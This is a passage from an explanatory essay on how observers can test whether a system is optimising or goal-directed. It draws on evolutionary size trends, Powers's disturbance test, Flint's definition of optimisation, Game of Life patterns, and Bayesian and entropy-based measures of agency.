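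The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that biologists had mistaken trends of this kind for progress. Raia et al. (2012) credit him and Steven Stanley with the idea that the average size of animals can increase because sizes spread out from a lower limit, which for mammals seems to be about 2 grams. Similarly, many companies start with one or two employees and none can have fewer than one, so the average company could get bigger over time even if established companies shrank as often as they grew.

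In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea called a trend "passive" if it comes from a boundary or some other local obstacle, and "driven" if a bias in one direction acts on lineages (lines of ancestors and descendants) across the whole range. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, objects that random processes are not really passive, since they also cause change, and says the important question is whether the change is consistently biased.

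Biologists have several ways to tell the two apart, one of which is to look at the minimum. After four periods, the smallest worms are still at size 1. They would be at size 5 if every species had grown by one size in each period. T. Ryan Gregory's review *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this difference with computer simulations in which the mean rises either way. But the minimum can mislead, because a few species may stay small while a strong bias acts on all the others, or the smallest animals may leave no fossils.

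A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants. If the trend is passive, worms of size 3 should have as many smaller descendants as larger ones in the next period, but if it is driven, more should be larger. The choice of ancestors matters, as *Evolutionary Trends* warns, because ancestors near the lower limit will probably have larger descendants in either case.

When ancestors are hard to identify, biologists can examine a subclade, a smaller group of related species within the larger one. The size distribution of all the worms is skewed, with many small species and a long tail of larger ones. Worms descended from an ancestor of size 20 are far from the boundary, so if the trend is passive, their sizes should spread about equally in both directions. If the same bias acts everywhere, the subclade should be skewed like the whole group.

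Whether a trend is driven or passive can depend on the scale. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a case where some groups consistently get larger and others consistently get smaller, so the trend within each group is driven. The overall trend is still passive, because the lower limit on size constrains only the shrinking groups.

A variable can also drift upwards by luck when there is no boundary. If someone tosses a coin 100 times and steps forward for heads and back for tails, she will typically end up about 10 steps from where she started, or about 100 steps away after 10,000 tosses. Mix describes how palaeobiologists use a random walk like this as a null model, which shows what would happen without a consistent bias. They ask whether a trait has changed more than they would expect from the random walk. If it has changed much less, this is evidence that something is holding it in place, so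 a variable that barely moves can be better evidence of selection than one that keeps rising.

### The size of marine animals

Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, tested the idea that animal lineages evolve towards larger size, which biologists call Cope's rule. They collected the body sizes of 17,208 genera, or groups of closely related species, from the past 542 million years. Mean body volume increased 150-fold since the Cambrian, the period in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils. The maximum increased more than 100,000-fold, and the minimum decreased less than 10-fold. According to *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (Stanford News, 2015), the increase in the mean is like the difference between a sea urchin 2 inches long and one nearly a foot long.

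The researchers compared the maximum, mean and minimum sizes with simulations that began with small species from each of five major animal groups. In these simulations, a species could give rise to a new one, stay as it was or go extinct, and a new species could be larger or smaller than its ancestor. An earlier conference abstract, *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (2014), describes three versions. In the first, new species were equally likely to be larger or smaller, with no limits on size. The second added a lower limit, like the one for the worms. In the third, new species were more likely to be larger, and this version fitted all three measures best. If the researchers had looked only at the minimum, they might have called the trend passive.

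This is better evidence of a bias than the rise in the mean alone, because the simulations show how much of a rise to expect from random change. However, Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020), in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, argue that the data omit many of the smallest animals, which rarely fossilise. The null models allowed for a minimum volume as low as a millionth of a cubic millimetre by the present, and the smallest known gastrotrich, a microscopic aquatic animal, comes close at about seven millionths. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell believe that including such animals would have changed the conclusion. It would weaken the evidence from the minimum and could lower the mean, but it would not explain why the largest animals grew so much. Noel Heim told Stanford News that random drift failed to account for the size of the increase in both the mean and the maximum.

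Even if random drift does not explain the increase, animals in general may not have been under steady pressure to get larger. Heim and colleagues concluded that most of the increase came from differences between classes, the large groups that make up each phylum. Classes whose members were already large produced more new genera. That raises the mean even if no lineage gets larger, just as the average height in a town rises if tall families have more children. Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* lists dinosaurs and North American fossil mammals among the groups where researchers have found Cope's rule, and insects and island lizards among those where they have not.

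### By-products of selection

Heim's team suspected that large animals did well because they could move faster, burrow more deeply or catch larger prey. But Jonathan Payne, a team member, told Stanford News that the team did not fully understand why the classes of large animals had diversified more. Perhaps these classes had more efficient gills, which let their members grow large and also helped them survive in poor water. If the survival advantage alone mattered, average size would have increased as a by-product.

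In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this possibility with a child's toy. The toy contains balls of several sizes and layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Each size has its own colour, and the smallest balls are green. When a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober said that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because their size lets them through the holes and their colour makes no difference.

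Someone who watched the green balls collect at the bottom could correctly predict that more would follow, both in this toy and in another of the same make. But if size and colour always went together, no amount of watching would show him which of the two determined whether a ball fell. To find out that colour was irrelevant, he would have to put in a small red ball, which would fall to the bottom, or a large green one, which would not.

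Mix uses Sober's distinction to limit what biologists can infer from the fossil record. A trait may spread because it helps its bearers survive, or because the gene for it lies close to another gene that does. Mix calls a change a "minimal trend" if it really occurred and isn't just a result of which fossils people found. A "directed trend" is a change that would be unlikely, given the null model, without some directional cause. Mix adds that the size of a directed trend measures the strength of the evidence for selection, not how strongly selection favoured that trait, since the trait may have spread along with another.

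GDP may rise as a by-product of companies' efforts to make a profit. A mill that installs faster looms to increase its profits will often raise GDP too. But if two mills can earn more by merging, closing one site and charging higher prices for less cloth, they have the same reason to do that, even though GDP may fall. In Sober's terms, there is selection for profit, and there is selection of practices that raise GDP as long as profit and GDP rise together.

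### Functions that never increase

An observer who can't find a familiar variable with a steady trend can often construct one. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system so that the number never increases as the system runs. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov used such functions in 1892 to study whether systems are stable. An example is the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, which friction reduces until the marble rests at the bottom. Reversing the sign of the energy gives a variable that never falls.

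Suppose a machine has four states and goes from A to B, from B to C, from C to D, and from D back to C. We can score each state by the number of steps left before the machine enters the loop between C and D. A scores 2, B scores 1, and C and D score 0, so the score never increases as the machine runs. If we changed these transitions at random, the same method would give us a new score that never increases. The method works for any machine with a finite number of states whose next state depends only on its present one, because such a machine must eventually repeat a state and then go round the same loop for ever.

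The American mathematician Charles Conley proved a similar result in the 1970s for systems that change continuously. His theorem covers any system that follows a fixed, continuous rule and whose possible states form a compact space. For a system described by a list of numbers, this means that the set of possible states is bounded and includes its own limits. Some states are recurrent in a loose sense, meaning that the system can return to them, or could if it received arbitrarily small nudges along the way. It passes through the others without coming back. For every such system, there is a continuous function that strictly decreases while the system is in non-recurrent states and stays constant while it moves among recurrent ones.

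Conley's theorem doesn't guarantee that the function changes. The hand of a clock returns to every position on the dial, so the function must have the same value at every position. But when a system leaves some states for good, the function falls, whatever the system is like and wherever it is going. The existence of such a function is therefore very weak evidence that the system is optimising anything. It resembles the objective function that assigned 1 to whatever sequence of drinks the tea drinker chose.

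A particular Lyapunov function can still be informative. A physicist can work out the marble's energy from its speed and the shape of the bowl before releasing it, and can then predict where it will come to rest from starting points nobody has tried. With the four-state machine, we had to know where every arrow led before we could assign the scores, so we could not learn anything new from them about where the machine would go.

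### What an optimisation claim adds to a trend

Suppose one observer claims that the government of the growing country is maximising GDP, while another attributes the trend to population growth. Both expect GDP to rise by 2 per cent next year, so they need to look at cases where their predictions differ.

One such case is a shock, such as a flood that closes a tenth of the country's factories. The first observer should expect the government to take new measures to raise output, and to choose them for their effect on GDP. The rival observer has no reason to expect this, but she might still expect GDP to recover, since the factories' owners will want to reopen them. The Ehrenfest urns also "recover" if someone moves 20 balls back to the left. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show which account is right, and disturbance experiments have to test for something more specific.

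Blocking the usual means of raising a variable gives a different kind of evidence about whether it is being optimised. Suppose a government has relied on exports, and its main trading partner closes the border. If the government is trying to raise GDP, it should look for other customers or turn to something unrelated to trade, such as building roads. If GDP was rising only because the trading partner was getting richer and buying more, there is no reason to expect a substitute. Similarly, if someone seals the left-hand urn, the balls inside it stay where they are, because the procedure has no other way of mixing them.

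The observer can also look for cases where GDP conflicts with whatever else might explain the government's choices. Most policies that increase GDP also bring in tax revenue and create jobs, and a government may want those things for their own sake. A useful test case separates properties that usually go together, as the small red ball does in Sober's toy. A shorter working week, for example, might lower GDP but leave people happier. If the government introduces one, that is evidence against the claim that it maximises GDP. The observer could reply that it maximises a mixture of GDP and leisure, but he should then say how much GDP it would give up for an extra hour of leisure, and keep to that figure when explaining later policies.

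GDP can also rise without any increase in what people receive. Suppose two parents each look after their own children, and then start looking after each other's, with each paying the other £300 a week. If statisticians count both payments, GDP goes up by £600 a week, although the children get no more care. A government that cared about living standards would have little reason to encourage such swaps. If a government subsidised them, and then dropped the subsidy when the statisticians stopped counting the payments, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing GDP itself.

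## Does the system return to its target when disturbed?

A homing torpedo turns whenever the ship it is chasing changes course. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used machines like this to argue that scientists could study purpose by observing behaviour. They called behaviour "teleological" if the system keeps correcting it according to how far it still is from its goal. They excluded a snake's strike at a frog because they thought it was too quick for the snake to correct.

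Later writers tried to say what this kind of correction involves. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) required the response to match the circumstances over a whole range of cases. A hunter who hits a bird flying left, for instance, must also have been able to hit it if it had flown right. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems as ones in which a change in one part compensates for a change in another. When the air gets colder, a person's blood vessels narrow and she shivers, so her temperature stays near 37 degrees. Nagel also required that either change could occur without the other if no mechanism linked them. This excludes a pendulum, because its displacement fixes the force that pulls it back.

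### Powers's test for a controlled variable

The American engineer William Powers turned these ideas into an experiment in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He thought that people and animals act to keep some of the things they perceive near preferred values, and that an observer could discover which things by disturbing them. His test runs roughly as follows:

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
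2. Work out how far a disturbance would move the variable if the system did nothing to oppose it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves that far, drop the guess and try another.
4. If it moves much less, check that the system's own actions opposed the disturbance.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, and check that the opposition ends.

Powers demonstrated the test with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end and a volunteer holds the other. The volunteer has privately decided to keep the knot above a dot on the table. If the bands are identical and the experimenter pulls her end back by 10 centimetres, the knot should move 5 centimetres towards her if he keeps his end still. Instead, he pulls his own end back by 10 centimetres, and the knot hardly moves.

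So far, he might just be copying her hand. To find out, she can give him a band twice as stiff as hers. If he is copying her, he will pull back 10 centimetres again and the knot will move about 3 centimetres towards him. If he is controlling the knot, he will pull back only 5 centimetres and the knot will stay where it is. She can then hide the knot under a card, and if he was relying on seeing it, he will no longer be able to keep it in place.

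The second step helps to separate control from settling. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a knock, but a steady sideways push equal to a tenth of its weight moves it up to where the slope is 1 in 10, as you would expect from the bowl's shape. If someone moves one extra ball to the left Ehrenfest urn after every fifth step, the count there settles at about 60 instead of 50, as you would expect from the drawing rule. By contrast, a thermostat with a powerful heater burns more fuel for as long as the window is open, to keep the room near its set temperature.

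A failed test doesn't prove there is no control. The heater may be too weak for a cold night, or the volunteer may not care if the knot is a centimetre off, so the experimenter should try disturbances of several sizes. The direction of the disturbance matters too, because Powers's test is designed to detect a preferred value, and a maximiser has none. If an oil discovery raises GDP by 5 per cent, a government holding GDP at a fixed level will cancel the increase, but one maximising GDP will keep it. A maximiser should resist only disturbances that lower the variable or get in the way of raising it.

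### Flint's definition of an optimising system

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a set of states, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set, the target set. The system must also keep tending towards the same target set when something perturbs it on the way.

Flint applies this to a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The target set contains the arrangements in which the house matches the blueprint, and the basin contains all arrangements with usable materials and builders fit to work. The builders are part of the system. Flint deliberately avoids assuming that every optimising system divides into an optimiser and something it acts on.

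He compares optimising systems on three measures. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be, without changing where it ends up. Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part being optimised. A robot moving a vase has high duality. It can cope if someone moves the vase, but a small change to its circuits may disable it. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target set and leave it still optimising. For example, changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it take the vase to a different shelf.

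### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's main example is a short computer program that stores an estimate, x, and has the objective function (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero when x² is 2. On each pass, the program computes the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x. If x is 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. Close to √2, each pass removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. The program stops when the slope is almost zero, with x at about 1.41421356.

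If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program will still bring it back to the target. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint claims that the program recovers from any number the computer can represent, but this is not true for a step size of 0.001.

| New value of the estimate | Estimate after one pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.888 | Returns to 1.414 |
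| −1 | −1.004 | Settles at −1.414 |
| 20 | −11.84 | Settles at −1.414 |
| 100 | −3,899 | Diverges |
| 0 | 0 | Stops at 0 |

When the estimate is 100, the slope is almost 4 million, so the program subtracts 3,999 and overshoots to −3,899. The next estimate is about 237 million, and on the sixth pass the estimate is too large for the computer to square. When the estimate is 0, the slope is zero because the objective function has a small peak there, and the program stops as if it had finished.

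Each pass multiplies x by 1.008 − 0.004x². When the magnitude of x is above 1.414, it shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires x² to be less than 502. The program therefore diverges from any starting value above about 22.4 or below about −22.4. With a step size of 0.0001, the limit would be about 70.7, so the size of the basin depends on the step size as well as the objective function.

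Whether the program recovers from −1 depends on the target set. If the claim is that the program minimises the objective function, the target set contains both 1.414 and −1.414, because both give the function its lowest value. If the claim is that the program finds the positive square root, the target set contains only 1.414, and −1 is outside the basin.

The program is also easy to retarget. If someone changes the 2 to a 3 in the line that computes the slope, the program will go to 1.732, the square root of three. Another line computes the value of the objective function, but the program never uses the result, so changing the 2 in that line has no effect.

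### Balls, bottle caps, livers and trees

A ball in a valley is an optimising system by Flint's definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and does so again if someone moves it. It is not very robust, since putting a fence across the slope or turning the ball into a cube will stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the fence. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, because a single wrong bit in its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree.

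The AI researcher Daniel Filan proposed two harder cases in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He was criticising a different kind of definition, under which a system optimises a function if the function's value is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap would, but Filan thought it absurd to call the cap an optimiser. His bank balance would be much lower without his liver, since he would be dead, but his liver is not optimising his bank balance.

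Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because water that gets out doesn't go back in. The basin, which is the set of states from which the system tends towards its target of having all the water in the bottle, therefore contains only the target states. One reader of his essay objected that an observer could include water outside the bottle in the basin, but the observer can't choose the basin freely because it depends on how the system behaves. The basin would be larger if the cap let water molecules in but not out, as in the reader's own example, because stray molecules in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle.

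Flint handles the liver differently, counting the person and the economy together as an optimising system for making money. He says the question of which part does the optimising generally has no answer. This seems to give up too soon, because Powers's test can distinguish the claim that the liver optimises for money from the claim that it regulates blood sugar. Filan's liver releases glucose when his blood sugar falls, but does nothing to restore his bank balance when he receives a bill for £10,000. A commenter on Filan's essay made a similar point, that the liver senses blood but not a bank account.

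Filan later found counterexamples of the opposite kind. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes optimisers that make no difference to the result. They are named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, in which a person decides to do something that would have happened anyway. For example, one thermostat may keep a room at 20 degrees while a second stands ready to take over if it fails. The room would be just as warm without the first thermostat, but the first is the one regulating it. An observer could confirm this by opening a window and seeing which thermostat's heater burns more fuel.

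A tree grows towards its full size even after losing a branch, and it may sprout again after being cut down at the base. Flint therefore counts it as an optimising system. He can't find an engine in it, since every cell contains the tree's DNA but no strand of DNA can do anything without the rest of the cell. This also makes a tree hard to retarget, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells.

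### Objections to the definition

An animal will eventually die from almost any starting state, whatever anyone does to delay it. Is the animal therefore an optimising system for death? One answer is that there are too many ways to be dead for the target set to be small. Flint similarly argues that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are close to maximum entropy.

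However, the size of a set depends on how the observer describes the states. With 100 balls in the Ehrenfest urns, the range from 40 to 60 on the left is a large target because it contains nearly all the arrangements of the balls. But an observer who records only the count sees 101 possible states, of which only 21 are in that range, so the same urns seem to be moving into a small target set.

A reader of Flint's essay gave another example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 8 bits, the target is one state in 256. If it has 64 bits, the target is one state in about 18 billion billion, but the program's task is no harder. The definition needs a way to measure size, and Flint doesn't provide one. Powers's test avoids this problem in the case of death, because nothing in a sick animal acts to undo a vet's cure.

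Whether a system counts as optimising also depends on the choice of target set. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimising system because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. But drag from the thin air eventually brings a satellite in low orbit down to Earth, from many different starting orbits and despite small pushes. If the target set is "on the ground", the satellite resembles the ball in the valley.

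The clause about perturbations in *The ground of optimization* adds something to the definition if it covers disturbances that keep coming. A review below the paper argues that the clause is redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a perturbation will, by the definition of a basin, reach the target. This is correct for a single perturbation, as long as the description of the state includes everything that someone might perturb. But a continuing perturbation can keep the system away from its target. If someone adds 0.01 to the square-root program's estimate after every pass, no single addition takes the estimate out of the basin, but it settles at about 1.83 instead of 1.41.

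The same review objects that agents can do more than optimising systems, because agents can steer towards an outcome without knowing their environment in advance. On this view, bacteria and runaway global warming might fit Flint's definition, but they pose very different problems from an AI system that learns.

Other cases have no target set. Flint notes that a person trying to make money has no upper limit, and some readers suggested replacing the target set with a score that keeps rising despite perturbations. This would cover that case, but the observer would have to specify the score before the test. Otherwise, the observer could use a Lyapunov function as the score, and one can be constructed for any system that leaves some states for good.

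Some optimisation methods have no intermediate state to disturb. If the farmer uses algebra to find the best pen in one step, there is no running estimate to overwrite. An observer can still change the problem, for instance by moving the track, and see whether the farmer finds the new answer.

### Patterns in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, to make Flint's ideas more precise. The game runs on an infinite grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* calls it a zero-player game, because the starting position determines everything that follows.

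Krakovna and Kumar match several patterns to his examples. A block, which is a square of four live cells, stays as it is if nothing touches it, like a bottle cap. A glider travels diagonally across the grid and, like a satellite, does not return to its old path if something deflects it. An eater destroys gliders that run into it and then regains its own shape, so the board ends up containing only the eater. They compare this to the ball in the valley. A hypothetical eater that moved around looking for other patterns would be like the valley with a robot.

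They define robustness in terms of contexts, the surroundings in which someone might place a pattern. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually has that property in every one of them. The basin of attraction is the largest such set. A context can include perturbations, such as a glider that will hit the pattern 50 steps later. The set of contexts affects the verdict. Even a block can absorb certain patterns, so it looks more like an eater in contexts that contain them.

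Krakovna and Kumar originally counted an empty board as an optimising system, because one or two stray live cells die out and leave it empty again. They then realised that every finite pattern can "recover" in this way if the stray cells are far enough from it. Powers's second step would have caught the problem, because the stray cells would have died even without the pattern. Their disappearance is therefore not evidence about the pattern.

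They define a pattern as retargetable if small changes can make it robust for different properties within the same set of contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, which produces a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can change its output. They suggest that retargetability may conflict with robustness, because a passing pattern could also change the input. They leave open how to measure the size of a change or of a target, but list several candidates, including the number of cells and the length of the shortest description.

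### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits. The measure takes the objective as given, so a high score doesn't show that anyone was aiming for that outcome. If someone draws ticket 617 at random from 1,024 numbered tickets, an observer can then rank 617 first and give the draw 10 bits. The observer could look for better evidence by swapping the ticket for another and seeing whether the person goes back for 617.

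Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that describing what the mind wants must shorten the whole description of events. Here it doesn't, because stating the preferred sequence takes as long as listing the flips.

A high score can be evidence against an optimiser, even if the observer fixed the ranking beforehand. A commenter on the essay supposed we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then count against an optimiser, although chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The observer therefore also needs to know how likely the result would be if an optimiser were at work.

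*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several ways to improve the measure. One is to replace the count of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if nobody acts. If the best of eight outcomes would happen half the time anyway, it scores 1 bit instead of 3. This also works when there are infinitely many outcomes. But the score depends on the choice of default, and some commenters objected that this makes it a measure of the observer's expectations. Another complaint was that the measure ignores how hard the result was to achieve. If one of two adjacent buttons produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits for the same effort.

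A second change takes account of how much better one outcome is than another. The observer measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what fraction of the default expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The result doesn't depend on the units or zero point of the utility scale, but it does depend on which outcome is the worst. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, the best scores about 0.9 bits. If the observer adds an impossible outcome worth minus a million, the score of the outcome worth 10 rises to about 1.6 bits.

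The essay also considers a result by the AI researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe with a suitable code. This gives a quantity in bits, but doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits even though the agent's choices stay the same. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists the properties its authors wanted from a measure and proves that no measure can have them all. It then presents a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that relaxes one of these requirements.

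## Does the objective predict behaviour better than a plain description?

Someone playing against a chess computer can often guess its next move without knowing how the program works. If it can safely take a queen, it probably will. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should do given certain beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do that. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. Dennett thought we are right to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

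Disturbance tests are awkward to apply to a chess computer because it has no preferred value to return to. But anyone can count how many of its moves they predict correctly and compare that with how many they could have predicted by other methods.

### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained his view with pictures made of 900 dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots to make five black bars, and random noise then changed some of the dots. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions can take fewer. If nine dots break the rule, locating each one takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the rule a few more. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

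The rule shortens the description less as the noise grows. When a quarter of the dots break the rule, even an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, and when half of them do, the rule doesn't shorten the description at all. The function that gave the tea drinker a score of 1 for her exact sequence of drinks doesn't shorten the description of her behaviour either.

Dennett's example of a chess computer built in the Game of Life shows a much larger saving in work. Such a pattern is possible in principle, because gliders and eaters can carry out any computation, but it would need trillions of cells. Someone could predict the computer's next move perfectly by applying Life's rules to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. If they knew that it was playing chess, and which groups of cells stood for which moves, they could instead guess the move in their head, though the guess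 might be wrong if the program played badly or a stray glider broke it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a thermostat: that it starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, and that it tries to keep the temperature close to the setting. The second description, which gives the thermostat an objective, is about as long as the first and leads to the same predictions if the thermostat can only switch the heater. An objective is even less useful for describing a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do.

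It can be natural to describe a system in terms of goals even if it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues mention one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This network can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win" is much shorter. But a beginner who can't tell good moves from bad ones can't use that shorter description to predict the network's moves. A fair comparison therefore has to include how much work it takes to get a prediction from each description, as well as its length.

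### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They assume that a system is either a device, which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or an agent, which chooses outputs to achieve a goal. An observer gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, watches the system, and then applies Bayes's rule:

probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that an agent would have behaved this way, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the probability that a device would have done so, averaged over all the rules the observer considers.

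The experimenters tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in the square ahead. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent takes a shortest path to one of the balloons. Devices and agents can both make mistakes. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths, so the calculation concerns only how the triangle appears to behave.

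The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and A for four of these paths. A lower number means the path is more probable under the hypothesis.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
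| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The straight path has a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent hypothesis and about 1 in 77 million under the device hypothesis, so the odds are 940 to 1 in favour of the agent hypothesis. The wasteful route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because a simple rule about the square ahead would be even less likely than an agent to produce it.

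The random path shows a weakness of the method. Guessing each of the 100 moves at random would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis. Bayes's rule still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it is applied here on the assumption that one of the two hypotheses is correct. So a high probability of being an agent might only mean that the device hypothesis scored even worse.

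The result also depends on what the observer allows an agent to do. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description 64.5, so the triangle looks like a device. If an agent can change its goal, the agent description scores 30.3 and the triangle looks like an agent. An observer could abuse this freedom by claiming a change of goal whenever the behaviour doesn't fit, as with the buyer whose tastes are said to change whenever her purchases are inconsistent. Orseau and colleagues limit this by giving each switch a low prior probability, so a description with many switches gets a worse score unless it predicts the moves much better.

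The agents in this experiment could only have balloons as goals. For a more general test, the observer could consider every goal and every rule that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs a higher probability. But a device's program can imitate any agent by including a planner. Its description is then longer than the agent's by at most the length of the planner, which limits how strongly the test can favour the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Everything might then look like an agent, which is the opposite problem, because the penalty doesn't apply to the time their agents spend planning. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. These adjustments are reasonable, but another observer could choose different ones and get different odds.

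### The gain over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness as how much more accurately an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which end the cheese is at and goes towards it with probability 0.8. To measure to what extent the mouse is pursuing the cheese, the observer assigns a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it, and then needs to know how a mouse with this goal would behave.

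A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but an imperfect one may have the same goal. The observer therefore considers every level of success, and for each level assumes the most random behaviour that achieves it. A mouse could succeed 80 per cent of the time by always finding the cheese on the right and finding it on the left 60 per cent of the time. But nothing about wanting cheese favours the right, so the observer assumes 80 per cent on both sides. The general formula for the probability of going towards the cheese is

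e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. When β is 0 the probability is 0.5, when β is ln 2 (about 0.69) it is 0.8, and as β grows it approaches 1.

The observer chooses the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, which here is ln 2. The accuracy of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse did. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the prediction's accuracy is 0 and the mouse's score is 0.69.

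The same calculation works for other mice and other goals.

| Mouse | Score for getting the cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

If a mouse always turns left and finds the cheese half the time, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its turns no better than chance, while the hypothesis that it wants to be on the left predicts them perfectly.

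The mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time is not missing it by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. Without this change, a score of 0.69 is evidence that the cheese affects where the mouse goes, but we can't tell from it whether the mouse wants the cheese.

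The measure has some useful properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, whereas under a simpler method it would have made the mouse look more goal-directed. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. Ten choices between left and right can give a score of up to 6.9, so a mouse in a long maze can score higher than one in a short corridor without being more goal-directed.

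The measure's main limitation is that it compares the goal with chance, not with a plain description of behaviour. A record that the perfect mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left, and right when it is on the right, predicts its behaviour as well as the goal does. If a mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left, such a record predicts better than the goal. The record gains 0.36 over chance, while the goal still gains only 0.19. To show that the goal adds something, the observer needs cases outside the record, such as a maze in which the mouse has to walk away from the cheese to get round a wall.

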